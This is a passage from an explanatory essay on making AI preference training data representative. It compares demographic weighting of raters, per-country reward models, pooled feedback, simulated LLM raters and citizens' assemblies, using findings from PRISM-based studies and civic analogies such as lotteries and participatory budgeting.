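The gap between those two results is puzzling if representativeness explains the improvement. Sana and colleagues prove that weighting everyone in this way gives the same training target as the average of all the panels the lottery could draw, so the weighted copy should have gained about as much as a typical panel's copy. The panel may have been a lucky draw, since they trained on only one, or its copy may have benefited from repetition. Every copy had the same number of training steps, so the panel's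 copy was trained on each of its 5,737 comparisons about 20 times, against twice for each comparison in the full dataset. When the researchers retrained the panel's copy with fewer steps, it still came first, by a slightly smaller margin. Their main comparison did not include a panel of 145 people drawn without quotas, which would have separated the effect of balance from the effect of size.

The panel also shows that people can fill quotas for a population they don't belong to. It resembled American adults on seven traits, but most of its members came from other countries. Only 56 of the 145 had joined through PRISM's American study, and 27 through the British one. An assembly for an American city would never seat the members from abroad, because it sends invitations only to local addresses.

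Weighting raters by reliability looks less promising than weighting them by demographics. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) tested whether demographic or psychological traits predict which raters give inconsistent judgements in PRISM and another dataset. A few traits were statistically significant predictors, but their effects were too small to be useful for screening or weighting raters.

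### Separate models or pooled feedback

New York lets each participating council district decide on its own budget. A developer could likewise train a reward model for each country. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven countries in PRISM, leaving out the United States and Britain because they represent majority opinion in the data. On average, a general reward model was right 58.6% of the time about which of two answers people in these countries would prefer, compared with 50% for guessing. Further training on each country's own judgements raised the average to 63.4%. The gain was nearly 12 points for Mexico and almost nothing for South Africa.

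None of the methods in their main comparison trained on a mix of PRISM judgements from several countries, so some of the gain may come from learning what PRISM's conversations look like. Their method also gives less weight to a judgement the more strongly the general model disagrees with it. This is meant to keep errors and extreme views from dominating, but it limits how far a country's model can depart from the majority. Where a country's raters disagreed with the general model, the final country models matched the raters' judgements only about 29% of the time. Group-informed consensus does nearly the opposite, since a group's strong objection sharply lowers a statement's score.

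Separate models would also let groups drift apart, as in the experiment by Törnberg and colleagues. They tested the opposite remedy, pooling feedback across audiences. The two copies disagreed on 31.9% of questions without pooling, 21.3% when a quarter of the feedback came from the whole population, and 10.0% when three-quarters did. These figures come from single runs with one small model. Like merging two skewed lists of volunteers before the draw, pooling helps when the skews run in opposite directions, but it can't add people who are missing from both.

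### Simulated raters

Another idea is to have AI models stand in for absent groups. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026), for example, uses models to rate safety from the perspectives of different demographic groups. The nearest civic counterpart is MRP, which estimates the views of people with a rare combination of traits from the answers of similar people. MRP starts from real answers to the question at hand, whereas a simulated rater may rely only on what the model learned in training.

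*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) found that a model's single estimate of how a gender group would rate a comment's toxicity was about as accurate as the average of three to five ratings by real members of the group. That is useful when a developer would otherwise ask one person, but 50 real raters would be much more accurate. Orlikowski and colleagues' findings also count against simulation, since even a model trained on thousands of real judgements could not use demographic traits to predict how a new person would rate.

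Models used as raters may not favour particular groups by much. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that, at their most biased, models were only about 5% more likely to agree with one demographic group than another. But even a model that agrees equally with every group doesn't give any of them a say. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that synthetic feedback shifts decisions away from the people who contribute data and towards the judging model and whoever writes its instructions.

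### Changing the choices or the decision-makers

Developers can also widen the range of answers that raters compare. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", instead of writing each one independently, the share of sets with an answer reflecting traditional values rose from 15% to 60% on average. Training on such sets taught models a wider range of preferences than training on independent answers from 21 models. Voters in participatory budgeting are similarly limited to the projects that somebody proposed and officials allowed onto the ballot.

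*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) suggests that developers could aim for the political preferences of a representative citizens' assembly instead of the midpoint on each issue. Members of such an assembly could discuss what a model should do, which crowdworkers comparing two answers cannot. It would also have the usual problems of assemblies, such as low acceptance rates for invitations and small panels. A company with users in many countries would first have to decide which countries' citizens to invite.
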